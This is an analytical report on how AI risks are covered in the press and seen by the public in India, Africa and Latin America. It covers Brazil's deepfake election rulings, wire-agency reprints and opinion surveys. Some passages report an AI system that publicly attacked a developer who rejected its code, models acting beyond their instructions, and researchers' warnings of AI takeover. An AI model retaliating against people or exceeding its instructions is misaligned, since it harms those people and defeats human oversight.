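TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), from March 2026, added several rules for the general election that October:

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, nobody may publish new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image or voice, even with a label.
- If a complainant would find it too hard to prove manipulation, a judge can require the person responsible for the content to explain how they used AI and show that the information is true.
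- Companies that offer AI systems may not let them recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks.

The main test came in July, when Flávio Bolsonaro, the leading challenger to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, showed an AI video of his father at a party convention. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest after his conviction for attempting a coup and could not make public statements. The avatar said it was a simulation and then endorsed Flávio.

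According to Correio Braziliense (2026), the defence called the avatar a "technological doll" and compared it to the paper dolls and masks that campaigns traditionally use. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes saw a possible breach of the court's restrictions on the former president. Lula's coalition complained to the TSE, whose judges met behind closed doors on August 18 to discuss how to handle deepfakes (Richter, 2026, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*). Newspapers covered each step, although the audience at the convention knew the video was artificial.

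On September 1 the TSE voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro, because the video was for a private event before the official start of his candidacy, according to AP (2026). In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined a deepfake as synthetic content with a degree of realism. AFP's *Brazil's Flavio Bolsonaro cleared after AI video of father backing election bid* (2026), which ran on Kenya's Citizen Digital site, reported the vote to acquit as 5–2, perhaps because the agency confused the two votes.

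The definition narrowed the ban to election advertising realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 other cases could depend on the ruling, including some involving fake endorsements and invented opinion polls.

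Both sides used the courts. Flávio Bolsonaro's party sued Lindbergh Farias, a left-wing member of Congress, over an unlabelled AI video posted on Instagram on June 13. By August 19 the case had reached the full TSE (2026), which had to decide whether to confirm one judge's ruling. Even a fast electoral court can take two months to settle a dispute over a video that people saw within hours.

Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reported that researchers had found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Decisions rose 356% in 2026, when parties had new rules to sue under and a national election gave them more reason to sue. The rise could also mean that deepfakes had become more common, but court decisions are a better measure of legal conflict than of the number of fakes.

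### How common AI-made political content is

Newspapers and courts mostly deal with content that somebody has already found suspicious. To learn how common AI-made content is, researchers need a sample that also includes ordinary messages. Garimella and Simon Chauchard described such a sample in *Nature* (2024). They asked nearly 500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to donate data from their WhatsApp groups, and collected about two million messages from August to October 2023.

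Garimella and Chauchard examined the 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", meaning each had passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-made images or video. These included pictures of a futuristic railway station, supposedly in the holy city of Ayodhya, and videos of muscular Hindu saints insulting Muslims. The researchers continued monitoring through the 2024 election and saw no significant spike in the political use of AI.

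The sample may not represent even Uttar Pradesh very well. *Nature* says the researchers chose users to be representative by age, religion, caste and other characteristics. But Garimella's earlier draft about the same research, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, describes a convenience sample of about 400 people from three villages. It reports fewer than a dozen AI-made items among more than 2,000. Both accounts describe AI-made content as rare, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

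The study probably undercounted. The researchers looked first for visible signs of AI, such as odd textures, so they were most likely to miss the most convincing fakes. The 1% also leaves out audio and text. Suppose they recognised only one AI-made item in four. With 23 items found, the true number would be 92:

92 / 1,858 ≈ 5%

That would still be a small share of viral messages. A bigger problem is that the figure dates from 2023, when a realistic video took more skill and money to make than it did by 2026, so it is weak evidence about recent campaigns.

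Other kinds of misleading and hateful content were far more common, according to the earlier draft. In it, Garimella argues that the BJP's network for distributing political messages on WhatsApp matters more than how easily AI can produce them. The political scientist Gilles Verniers said in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* that misinformation has long been part of Indian political strategy.

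A WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI fakes gave a similar result during the 2024 election. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs the tipline, wrote in a World Economic Forum article (2024) that it had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files and found few deepfakes. It found more synthetic audio, which the 1% figure leaves out. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, told BusinessWorld that most of the content came from simple editing. People sent in clips because they suspected AI, so the tipline's sample should overstate how often AI was used.

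The Brazilian counts from 2026 are more recent, but they measure different things. Lupa, a fact-checking agency, produced two of them. The third came from an observatory run by the research organisations Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, which had also tracked the municipal elections for Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections*. The table's Brazilian rows come from Balduino's *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (2026), Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) and Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026).

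| Reported by | Content examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | August–October 2023 | About 1% had AI-made images or video |
| Balduino | 413 AI-made political posts in Brazil | January 1–August 16, 2026 | 60% satire; nearly two-thirds unlabelled |
| Agência Brasil | 314 suspicious items in Brazil | August 16–26, 2026 | 282 (90%) used AI |
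| Jornal de Brasília | 920 AI-made items in Brazil | August 16–September 28, 2026 | 554 (60%) were deepfakes |

Only the first row shows how common AI was among ordinary content. The 90% in the third row means Lupa's suspicions were usually right, and the 60% in the last row is a share of only the AI-made items. A headline saying deepfakes "dominate" AI posts can easily make readers think deepfakes dominate the campaign.

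*Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) reports 554 deepfakes in Brazil over 44 days, or almost 13 a day. Lupa could not see every private group, so the real number was probably higher. Lula was the most frequent victim in the August count, with 115 fakes, followed by Flávio Bolsonaro with 56. At least 37 unlabelled AI items came from candidates' official accounts.

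The counts don't show a surge as the vote approached. Lupa found about 26 AI-made items a day in the first 11 days and 21 a day over the full 44. If the longer count includes the earlier items, the rate after August 26 was about 19 a day. But the number of items fact-checkers find also depends on how many people they have and where they look.

The same problem affects Lupa's annual figures. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reported a rise of 308%, to slightly more than four times the 2024 figure. Brazil had elections in 2024 and none in 2025, so a campaign does not explain the rise. Better and cheaper tools probably explain it, though fact-checkers may also have chosen to examine more AI content.

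### Whether deepfakes are the dominant danger in the news

Malicious use was the most common kind of harm in Allaham and colleagues' Indian sample, appearing in 34.5% of articles that reported harm from AI, compared with 28.9% for socioeconomic and environmental harm. In South African outlets, socioeconomic and environmental harm was more common, at 44.6% compared with 32.5% for malicious use. This evidence could support the claim that deepfakes are the dominant AI danger in the Indian press, but not in the South African press.

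The evidence is weak even for India. The study's malicious use category includes cyberattacks, fraud and weapons as well as disinformation, and other false information is in a separate category, so neither is a count of deepfake stories. Malicious use also ranked first in Britain and Australia, where its share was about 38%, higher than in India. Its first place in India therefore doesn't show a particular Indian concern.

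The ranking also does not show how rarely Indian articles mentioned harm at all. Malicious use appeared in about 9% of all AI articles in India and 14% in South Africa, even though it was not the leading harm in South Africa. Both countries held national elections in 2024, during the period the study covers, which may have raised their figures.

The topics for Brazil are narrower, which allows a closer look. In Hernandes and Corsi's main model, the topic on elections and regulation has 290 articles, the one on fake images and other misuse has 524, and the one on students who made pornographic deepfakes of classmates has 27. Together they contain 841 of the 3,560 articles, or 24%. Some of these articles are not about harmful deepfakes. The topic on fake images, for example, includes articles on using AI to recreate the voices of dead singers.

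The second model assigns 228 articles to elections and 203 to deepfakes, a total of 431, or 12%. The true share depends on how one counts articles that mention fakes only briefly, but coverage is substantial in both models. The main model's topic on AI at work is still larger than the three topics combined.

Deepfakes stand out among the social issues. The three topics account for 841 of the 927 articles that Hernandes and Corsi grouped under "society", and the other 86 are mostly hopeful pieces about health care. But they put job losses under "economy", so the comparison leaves out the main competing concern. The comparison also ends seven months before the 2024 elections, so it misses the campaign. Sandoval counted fears directly in Argentina and found that the fear of being replaced by machines was more common than the fear of being deceived.

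Deepfakes are one of the most visible AI dangers in the Indian and Brazilian press, though the data do not establish that they are the leading one in either country. There are no figures on this for most African countries.

### Deepfakes and interest in catastrophic risk

Deepfake stories might crowd out coverage of catastrophic risk. A newsroom with one technology reporter can cover a limited number of stories, and it will usually choose a fake video of the president over a paper on whether AI systems deceive their testers. The best evidence for this is Hernandes and Corsi's finding that Brazilian coverage of bills to regulate AI also concentrated on deepfakes. Readers of those articles could easily conclude that regulating AI means labelling videos.

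The amount of AI news is not fixed. When Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, issued its rules in February 2024, the number of AI articles rose well above normal, so the new stories did not simply replace other AI coverage. A deepfake story may instead take the place of a phone review or another campaign report. Catastrophic risk also got little attention before deepfakes became common, and deepfakes could not have caused that earlier lack of coverage.

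More hopefully, deepfakes may give people a first concrete case of harm from AI and experience of governments responding to it. Brazil moved within two years from labels and bans to duties for AI companies. In August 2026 its electoral court, the TSE, agreed with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, to create a list of "forbidden voices" of candidates and election officials, according to its *Eleições 2026* (2026). The rule that can make the person responsible for a video prove that it is lawful resembles some proposals for frontier AI, which would make developers show that a model is safe before they release it.

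Countries can share such experience. In July 2026 Brazilian officials discussed their approach at a forum held by India's Election Commission (TSE, 2026). Countries that cooperate on election fakes might find it easier to work together on other AI rules, but election officials have little to do with testing frontier models.

Remedies for deepfakes also work differently from those for catastrophic AI risk. A court can limit the damage from a fake video by having it removed after people complain, but it cannot undo the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Rules for catastrophic risk therefore have to work before the harm happens. People who are used to labels and takedowns may expect them to be enough for frontier AI.

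Bad experiences with deepfake rules could turn people against AI regulation. Archegas (2026), in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, pointed to novel interpretations and difficulties in applying Brazil's rules. If people come to see such rules as censorship, or as a weapon for the party with better lawyers, they may also distrust a proposal to inspect AI laboratories.

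Nobody appears to have tested either effect, but the events of September 2026 could be used to test one of them. The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development at the height of Brazil's election campaign, while Argentina, Chile and Mexico had no national election. If deepfakes crowd out coverage of catastrophic risk, Brazilian newspapers should have given those warnings less space than newspapers in the other three countries, and less than they gave similar warnings outside a campaign. To test the more hopeful effect, researchers could show some people a deepfake story and others an unrelated one, then ask both groups whether they would support international limits on frontier AI.

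## Wire agencies, reprints and press releases as sources of AI news

AFP and Reuters supplied about a fifth of the AI articles in the largest sample of African news sites, and a gadget website and company press releases together supplied slightly more. Brazilian outlets also reprint foreign AI coverage. The researchers who counted this material did not sort warnings of catastrophe by author, so their figures don't show whether most such warnings come from abroad. Some do arrive through wire agencies. In 2026, Indian outlets printed a few AFP stories about extinction warnings, and in September Indian columnists wrote about the subject soon afterwards.

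### From the bureau to the reader

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP at the AI summit in New Delhi that technology executives were in an arms race that could wipe out humanity. AFP sent the story to its subscribers with the byline of its reporter, Katie Forster, and a dateline giving the place of reporting, and each outlet then decided what to do with it.

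An editor typically picks a story from a long feed, writes a new headline, chooses a photograph and may shorten the text. Agency writers put the main facts first so that editors can cut from the end, which often removes background and second opinions first. Some outlets credit the agency at the top, some in small print, and some not at all.

News sites sometimes republish material without editing it. AllAfrica, a website that collects African news, carried a summary that Nkoala and three colleagues had written of their own research. According to a notice below the summary, allAfrica publishes around 600 reports a day and has no legal right to edit or correct those from other publishers.

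Agency copy costs less than original reporting. A subscription usually covers a whole feed, and each extra story takes only a few minutes of an editor's time. An original article on losing control of AI might require a reporter to spend several days reading technical papers and finding people who could explain them. Specialist reporters are expensive and therefore rare, as Hernandes and Corsi point out, and the generalists who do this work instead are under pressure to produce more. Material from public relations agencies is easier for them to use. Even specialised sites face this pressure. Earlier research on five Brazilian technology sites found that each published about 50 articles a day on average, including football TV schedules and lists of products to buy.

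Some wire copy comes from Indian agencies. The Press Trust of India (PTI), which Indian newspapers own jointly, wrote the report on the TCS layoffs that *The Week* published unedited. Asian News International (ANI), a private agency best known for video, covered the American order against Anthropic in June. The Adani Group took control of a third agency, the Indo-Asian News Service (IANS), in 2023. These agencies have reporters across India, but for news about a company in San Francisco they usually depend on statements issued there or on foreign partners, so readers can't tell from an ANI credit where a story's ideas came from.

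In Latin America, outlets can buy Spanish-language copy from AFP, Reuters and Spain's state-owned agency, EFE, so the same EFE story can run in Mexico City and Santiago. Brazilian outlets, which need copy in Portuguese, can reprint stories from Agência Brasil, the federal government's news agency, for free. Mexico closed its state news agency, Notimex, in 2023, and Argentina closed its own, Télam, a few months later.

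### The dispute over news flows

Complaints about foreign news agencies are much older than AI. In the 1970s, most newspapers in Africa, Asia and Latin America got their foreign news from four Western agencies: AP, United Press International, Reuters and AFP. Kenyans often read about Ghana or India in stories that editors in London, Paris or New York had chosen. Governments of newly independent countries complained that those editors wanted few stories from poorer countries except those about coups, famines and other disasters. In 1975, several of these governments began exchanging stories through a pool of their national news agencies.

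UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, then set up a commission under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister. Its members included the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the Indian editor B. G. Verghese. Its report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), called for a more balanced flow of news and for stronger media in poorer countries. The report also condemned censorship, but Western governments and publishers feared that authoritarian rulers would use its proposals as an excuse to license journalists. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain a year later, partly because of this dispute, and the proposals faded.

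Foreign editors decided much of what Africans read about one another, but many of the state news agencies that governments offered as a remedy mainly distributed official announcements.

The old complaint was about how foreigners portrayed poorer countries, so it only partly fits news about AI. Most events in frontier AI happen at a few American and Chinese companies, and reports of them would come from the US and China even if every country had an excellent news agency. But a newsroom in Nairobi or Pune can still choose whether to ask a local researcher what an American warning means for its readers.

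### Who wrote the African articles

Nkoala and colleagues recorded who was credited for the 724 articles in their sample, which covers June 2022 to December 2023. The table gives their percentages for the main outside suppliers, with approximate article counts calculated from them.

| Supplier | Share of articles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AFP | 15% | 109 |
| Research Snipers | 13% | 94 |
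| Press releases | 9% | 65 |
| Reuters | 6% | 43 |
| BBC | 2% | 14 |
| CNN | 1% | 7 |

African readers got both warnings about AI and scepticism about those warnings from the AFP stories. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many researchers called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Ghanaian site Yen ran an AFP story headlined "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics". In July Eye Radio in South Sudan published a lighter AFP item about a United Nations event with robots that "reckon they could run the world better".

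Research Snipers, a website about technology companies, phones and gadgets, supplied articles such as one on Libya's *Tripoli Post* site about using AI to analyse the property market. The press releases announced new products, services and projects. Research Snipers and press releases together made up 22% of the sample, slightly more than AFP and Reuters, and neither was a likely source of articles about human extinction.

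The sampling may have exaggerated the importance of Research Snipers. Libya accounted for 9% of the articles selected but only 1.5% of those found, because the researchers limited the number from larger countries. A supplier used only by Libyan sites would therefore look about six times as important as it was. The published results do not break down Research Snipers' articles by country.

In the articles Nkoala and colleagues studied, African journalists, news organisations and content creators produced 29% of the coverage, while Western news organisations produced 21% and individual Western journalists 5%. These figures do not quite support the study's conclusion that Western authors dominate. Authors from outside Africa did produce more than African ones, but only when the 12% from Asian news organisations is included, which brings their share to 38%. Researchers, whom Nkoala and colleagues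 want to hear more from, wrote only 4%.

These categories are inconsistent. AFP, Reuters, the BBC and CNN add up to 24%, more than the 21% for all Western news organisations, perhaps because stories with a named reporter were counted under "journalists". African news organisations have a separate category of 4%, although the 29% seems to include them already.

Credits can also mislead about where an article came from. The Zambian and Ugandan articles of May 2023 that repeated phrases from a BBC report on Geoffrey Hinton might count as African or British, depending on their bylines. Outlets are more likely to remove an agency's name than to add one falsely, so the true share of agency material is probably higher than the table shows.

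### Foreign material in Brazilian news

The Brazilian evidence on reprints is thin. Hernandes and Corsi report that texts from the BBC World Service dominated the topic on fake images and other misuse, but they closely read only the ten most typical of its 524 articles, so the finding may apply to fewer than ten texts. Some of the reprints could also be Brazilian reporting for a British organisation, because the BBC employs Brazilian journalists who write in Portuguese.

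*The New York Times* was the most common four-word phrase in the collection, with 119 mentions, so it appeared in at most 3.3% of the 3,560 articles. Some mentions were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, while others came from articles supplied by its licensing service or local stories that cited its reporting. The mentions show that Brazilian outlets followed the newspaper, but the count doesn't measure how often they reprinted it.

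Of the 20 names that Hernandes and Corsi found most often, 15 were technology companies, their products or their leaders, but frequent mentions do not show that industry supplied the stories. To measure companies' influence as sources, researchers would need to record whom reporters quote and count how many stories originate in a company announcement.

Hernandes and Corsi also compared how many AI articles the ten most prolific outlets published each day. The correlation was positive for every pair of outlets, ranging from 0.37 to 0.73, where 1 means that the two daily counts rose and fell exactly together. Hernandes and Corsi attribute this to outlets reacting to the same events, such as the Brazilian launch of Google's Bard. Shared copy may also be a cause, because outlets that subscribe to the same agencies would publish more on the same days even without any reporting of their own. Comparing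 the wording of their articles would show how much each cause contributes.

### Whether catastrophic risk comes mostly by wire

The African figures cover every kind of AI article, from medicine to marketing, and the Brazilian reprints were mainly about fake images, so neither directly measures the share of catastrophe coverage that came from agencies. They do show how much agency stories would have to differ from other stories for the claim to hold.

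AFP and Reuters wrote 21% of the African sample. If their stories mentioned catastrophe exactly as often as the other 79%, the two agencies would supply 21% of the mentions. To supply more than half, their stories would have to mention it more than 3.8 times as often:

79 / 21 ≈ 3.8

Suppose 10% of the roughly 152 agency stories mentioned catastrophe, along with 2% of the other 572 articles. The agencies would then account for about 15 of the 26 articles that mentioned it, or 57%. Such a large difference is possible because agencies report on open letters, resignations and speeches by prominent researchers, while the rest of the sample includes all the press releases and gadget news. But these rates are invented, and someone would have to read the articles to find the real ones.

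Coverage elsewhere gives reasons to doubt the strong form of the claim. Indian newspapers ran their own editorials, columns and interviews about extinction in the autumn of 2026. In Argentina, Sandoval judged that only 44% of AI articles in five outlets were clearly the outlets' own work. That is still a good deal of local writing, though much of the rest could have been agency copy.

Imported coverage also often leads to local coverage, so the claim is wrong to present them as alternatives. A columnist in Delhi who writes about a resignation in San Francisco will often have learned of it from a wire agency. The column is then local work prompted by foreign news. A study that labelled each article only "wire" or "own" would not show this connection.

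### Three warnings from 2026

The following cases illustrate how warnings spread. They are too few to show what was typical, and they cover India more than Africa or Latin America.

#### Stuart Russell in New Delhi

NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) is an almost word-for-word copy of AFP's February story, which also ran in the United States as Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. NDTV keeps every paragraph of that version but omits the dateline and Forster's name. A note at the end attributes the story to "a syndicated feed" without naming the agency, although the opening sentence mentions that Russell was speaking to AFP.

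NDTV wrote its own headline, which paraphrased Russell but put "Russian Roulette With Humanity" in quotation marks. He had accused governments of letting companies play Russian roulette "with every human being on earth". There are also small differences in grammar and punctuation, although according to the note, staff edited only the headline. These may come from a corrected version that AFP sent later.

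The AFP article was foreign copy, but a good deal of it was about India. It reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years. It also mentioned the fall in outsourcing companies' shares and Russell's view that India's back-office jobs were "ripe for replacement". The article thus covered development, unemployment and extinction, but it included no Indian response to the warning about extinction. Only Russell discussed that danger at any length.

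Local reporting can add material that the agencies left out, but it is not necessarily more careful. *'Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer'* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Kerala Kaumudi, drew on remarks that Russell made on a television programme at the summit. Russell described an AI system that wrote a public attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. The newspaper added that the system had acted with "a sense of revenge", but the behaviour alone does not establish that it felt that emotion.

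#### The September resignation

On September 9, three days before Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, The New Indian Express reported the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. The article, *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), lists AFP as its author, has a San Francisco dateline and appeared in the newspaper's world section.

The headline added that a "safety executive backs claim". The executive, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, put the risk that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% over the next decade. His estimate supports the claim that extinction is possible, but it is not a prediction of extinction by 2030. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think both people had given the same date.

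The Indian editorials and columns on the subject followed later that month. The timing fits the idea that agency news prompted them, but the writers could also have learned of the resignation from social media or American websites.

#### Paul Christiano in Toronto

Christiano's November lectures show how much a warning can change before it reaches another language. Wells (2026) quoted the opening at length in *Driverless*. Christiano warned of a takeover within three years, then defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and people cannot stop them. Christiano said an individual who tried would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the American military.

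News stories shortened this in different ways. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, led with Christiano's statement that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The *Newsweek* article then described the three-year warning as a suggestion that AI "may try to take over". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, focused the headline on the three-year deadline.

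RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, covered the lecture in *Directivo de OpenAI advierte que la IA podría convertirse pronto en una* (2026). Its summary also mentioned AI systems trying to take control. Predicting an attempt is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover, because people might defeat the attempt.

The Spanish headline called Christiano a *directivo* of OpenAI, which can mean either an executive or a board member. As Gibbs reported, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Readers who took Christiano for a company manager might suspect a sales tactic, but they would have less reason to if they knew about this criticism.

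RT en Español has a large audience in Latin America, but it is not a Latin American newsroom or a neutral supplier. Its story, like Sputnik Brasil's coverage of the June withdrawal, shows that AI news also comes from foreign outlets other than Western agencies. It is unclear whether newspapers in Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria or Kenya carried any of these three warnings. The nearest Brazilian comparison is *Estado de Minas*, which ran a short AFP item when Anthropic withdrew its models in June and published its own opinion article five days later.

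### Measuring reused text

Credits are unreliable, so researchers also look for copied wording. A common method is to divide one text into every possible sequence of five consecutive words and calculate what share of them appears in another text:

Share reused = sequences in the article that also appear in the agency story / all sequences in the article

Visayan Daily Star's *Proceed with caution*, from the Philippines, is a useful example because it reworded AFP's Russell story. Its first sentence has 33 words, which gives 29 five-word sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). The first 21 words, which contain 17 of these sequences, are identical to AFP's. The newspaper then wrote that Russell "warned recently" where AFP had "told AFP on Tuesday", and none of the remaining sequences match, so the overlap is 17 / 29, or 59%. The change also removed the agency's name from the sentence.

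The table shows the first three sentences, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

| Sentence | Five-word sequences | Found in AFP's story | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Second | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Third | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| All three | 69 | 38 | 55% |

The second sentence would have scored slightly higher if the newspaper had spelled "Berkeley" correctly. The third rewords AFP's point that world leaders must act together to save the species, so the software finds no match. A low score therefore does not prove that a journalist worked independently.

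High scores can also be misleading, because two reporters at the same press conference may use the same long quotation, or two newspapers may have copied the same press release. Researchers usually remove quotations or read the high-scoring pairs themselves.

When an editor has cut an agency story, the overlap score depends on which text is measured against the other. If a newspaper prints the first five paragraphs of a 20-paragraph story, 100% of the newspaper's text appears in the agency's version, but only about a quarter of the agency's text appears in the newspaper, assuming the paragraphs are equally long. Calculating both figures shows how much the newspaper copied and how much it left out.

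The method fails almost completely on translated stories, because a Hindi or Portuguese version shares few word sequences with the English original apart from names. Researchers could compare Brazilian articles with AFP's Portuguese service, but to detect stories that newsrooms translated themselves, they would need software that compares meaning, as well as bilingual readers to check the results. Without this step, a study would underestimate foreign influence, especially in the least-studied languages.

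### What wire copy gives readers

A newsroom without an AI reporter often has no realistic way to cover AI news except by running an agency story. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an AP article, shows how much useful explanation such a story can provide. It reported Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, distinguished the danger of criminals using AI to spread a deadly disease from that of AI systems acting on their own, and gave actual incidents for context. AP published it two days after Amodei called for slower development, and few small newspapers could have produced such an article that quickly.

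The evidence in such articles often comes from AI companies, even when the news is bad for them. Veiga relied on Anthropic's disclosures about malicious users, and on announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had acted beyond their instructions. Reporters have little choice, since outsiders can rarely see what happens inside these companies. An African or Brazilian outlet that reprints the article gets the company's account second-hand and has no practical way to check it.

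Mistakes spread easily for the same reason. When AFP gave the wrong vote count in the Brazilian ruling on Flávio Bolsonaro's AI video, a Kenyan site repeated the error. Readers who see one claim on five sites may think five newsrooms confirmed it, when all five used the same agency text.

Agency writers also have to serve customers in many countries, so they tend to explain what a warning means for Washington or for the companies involved. A reader in Lagos may want to know whether Nigerian banks could withstand an attack by AI agents, or whether the Nigerian government has any say over how such agents are tested. An editor could add a few paragraphs on these questions to an AP story after one or two calls to local experts. This would cost far less than employing a specialist, and would show readers how the danger applies to them.

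## What the public in these countries believes about AI

In early 2025 Brazilians were almost as worried about AI as Americans, while Indians, Nigerians, Kenyans and South Africans were less worried. Many of the Indians and Africans surveyed had heard little or nothing about AI, so news about it can explain only part of their answers. No published survey appears to give national figures for how many people in these countries expect AI to cause human extinction or want companies to slow its development.

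### Concern and excitement

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares views in 25 countries for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and April 2025, interviewers spoke face to face with national samples of adults in India, three African countries and three Latin American countries, not including Chile. They asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel.

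| | Had heard at least a little about AI | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| South Africa | 61% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Kenya | 48% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| Mexico | 72% | 35% | 47% | 13% | 6% |
| Argentina | 72% | 39% | 41% | 13% | 6% |
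| Brazil | 69% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Germany | 96% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Britain | 90% | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| United States | 95% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |

Rich and poor countries overlapped in their answers. Germans were about as concerned as Kenyans and South Africans, and Argentines were about as concerned as Britons. India's figure is low partly because a quarter of respondents gave no answer. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, still only half the American share.

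Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. In its 2025 survey, 65% of Indians were excited and 66% nervous, according to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*. Indians were more nervous than the international average, which was 52% according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Pew's data are compatible with these results. If people who felt equally concerned and excited are counted in both groups, 58% of Indians expressed concern and 55% excitement.

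The 2026 Ipsos survey covered 32 countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons as more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most of the other countries. Comparing India with the United States therefore exaggerates the difference between India and the West as a whole.

### Who answers online surveys

Several well-known surveys rely on online panels, which miss the people who know least about AI. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) covers 13,515 internet users in 16 countries. In Africa 76% said they trusted AI, compared with 59% in Latin America, 41% in Europe and 31% in North America. But the African sample consisted of about 1,000 internet users in Kenya and South Africa. When Pew interviewed Kenyans face to face around the same time, 49% had heard nothing at all about AI.

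The largest study has a similar weakness. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Trust was also higher among people who were younger, university-educated or well paid. Online panels in India and Africa contain too many such people, so they probably overstate how much the whole population trusts AI.

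This bias may not explain the whole gap. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the difference between emerging and advanced economies remained after adjustment for age and education. Such an adjustment gives more weight to the older and less educated people who did respond, but it can't add the opinions of people who are never online.

Sampling may also explain why survey results for Brazil differ. Pew found that Brazilians were among the people most concerned about AI worldwide. CARMA's 2025 survey, as reported by Middle East AI News, placed Brazil among the four countries most favourable to AI. In Pew's sample, 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. A survey that reached few older Brazilians would therefore make the country look much less concerned.

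### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew also asked how much people trusted four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table shows the share who had some or a lot of trust.

| | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
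| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |

India's 89% was the highest figure in the survey, but it says little about AI. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard anything about the technology. Even if every one of them trusted India to regulate it, at least another 43% of the sample must have expressed trust without saying they had heard of AI:

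89% − 46% = 43%

Interviewers briefly explained what AI was, but these respondents were probably expressing general confidence in their country or its government. Some may also have hesitated to criticise the government to a stranger. In Ipsos' survey, 65% of Indian respondents, who are more urban and educated than the population as a whole, trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly.

Nigerians and Kenyans trusted the American and Chinese governments more than their own. This doesn't fit well with the newspaper columns that warn Africans about foreign control of AI. Perhaps few people share the columnists' worries, or perhaps people share them but expect even less of their own officials. The interviews took place more than a year before the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and opinions of American regulation may have changed since.

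People who trust AI may still want stricter rules. In *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025), 86% of African respondents agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI, compared with 80% in both Latin America and North America. Hampson and colleagues suggest that people welcome new technology because they believe good governance will keep it accountable. That is possible, but people also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and these respondents heard no argument about the possible drawbacks of regulation. Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, 70% of people thought regulation was necessary and 76% expected international laws.

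### Fear of losing control

The best recent evidence on public fear of losing control of AI is a poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

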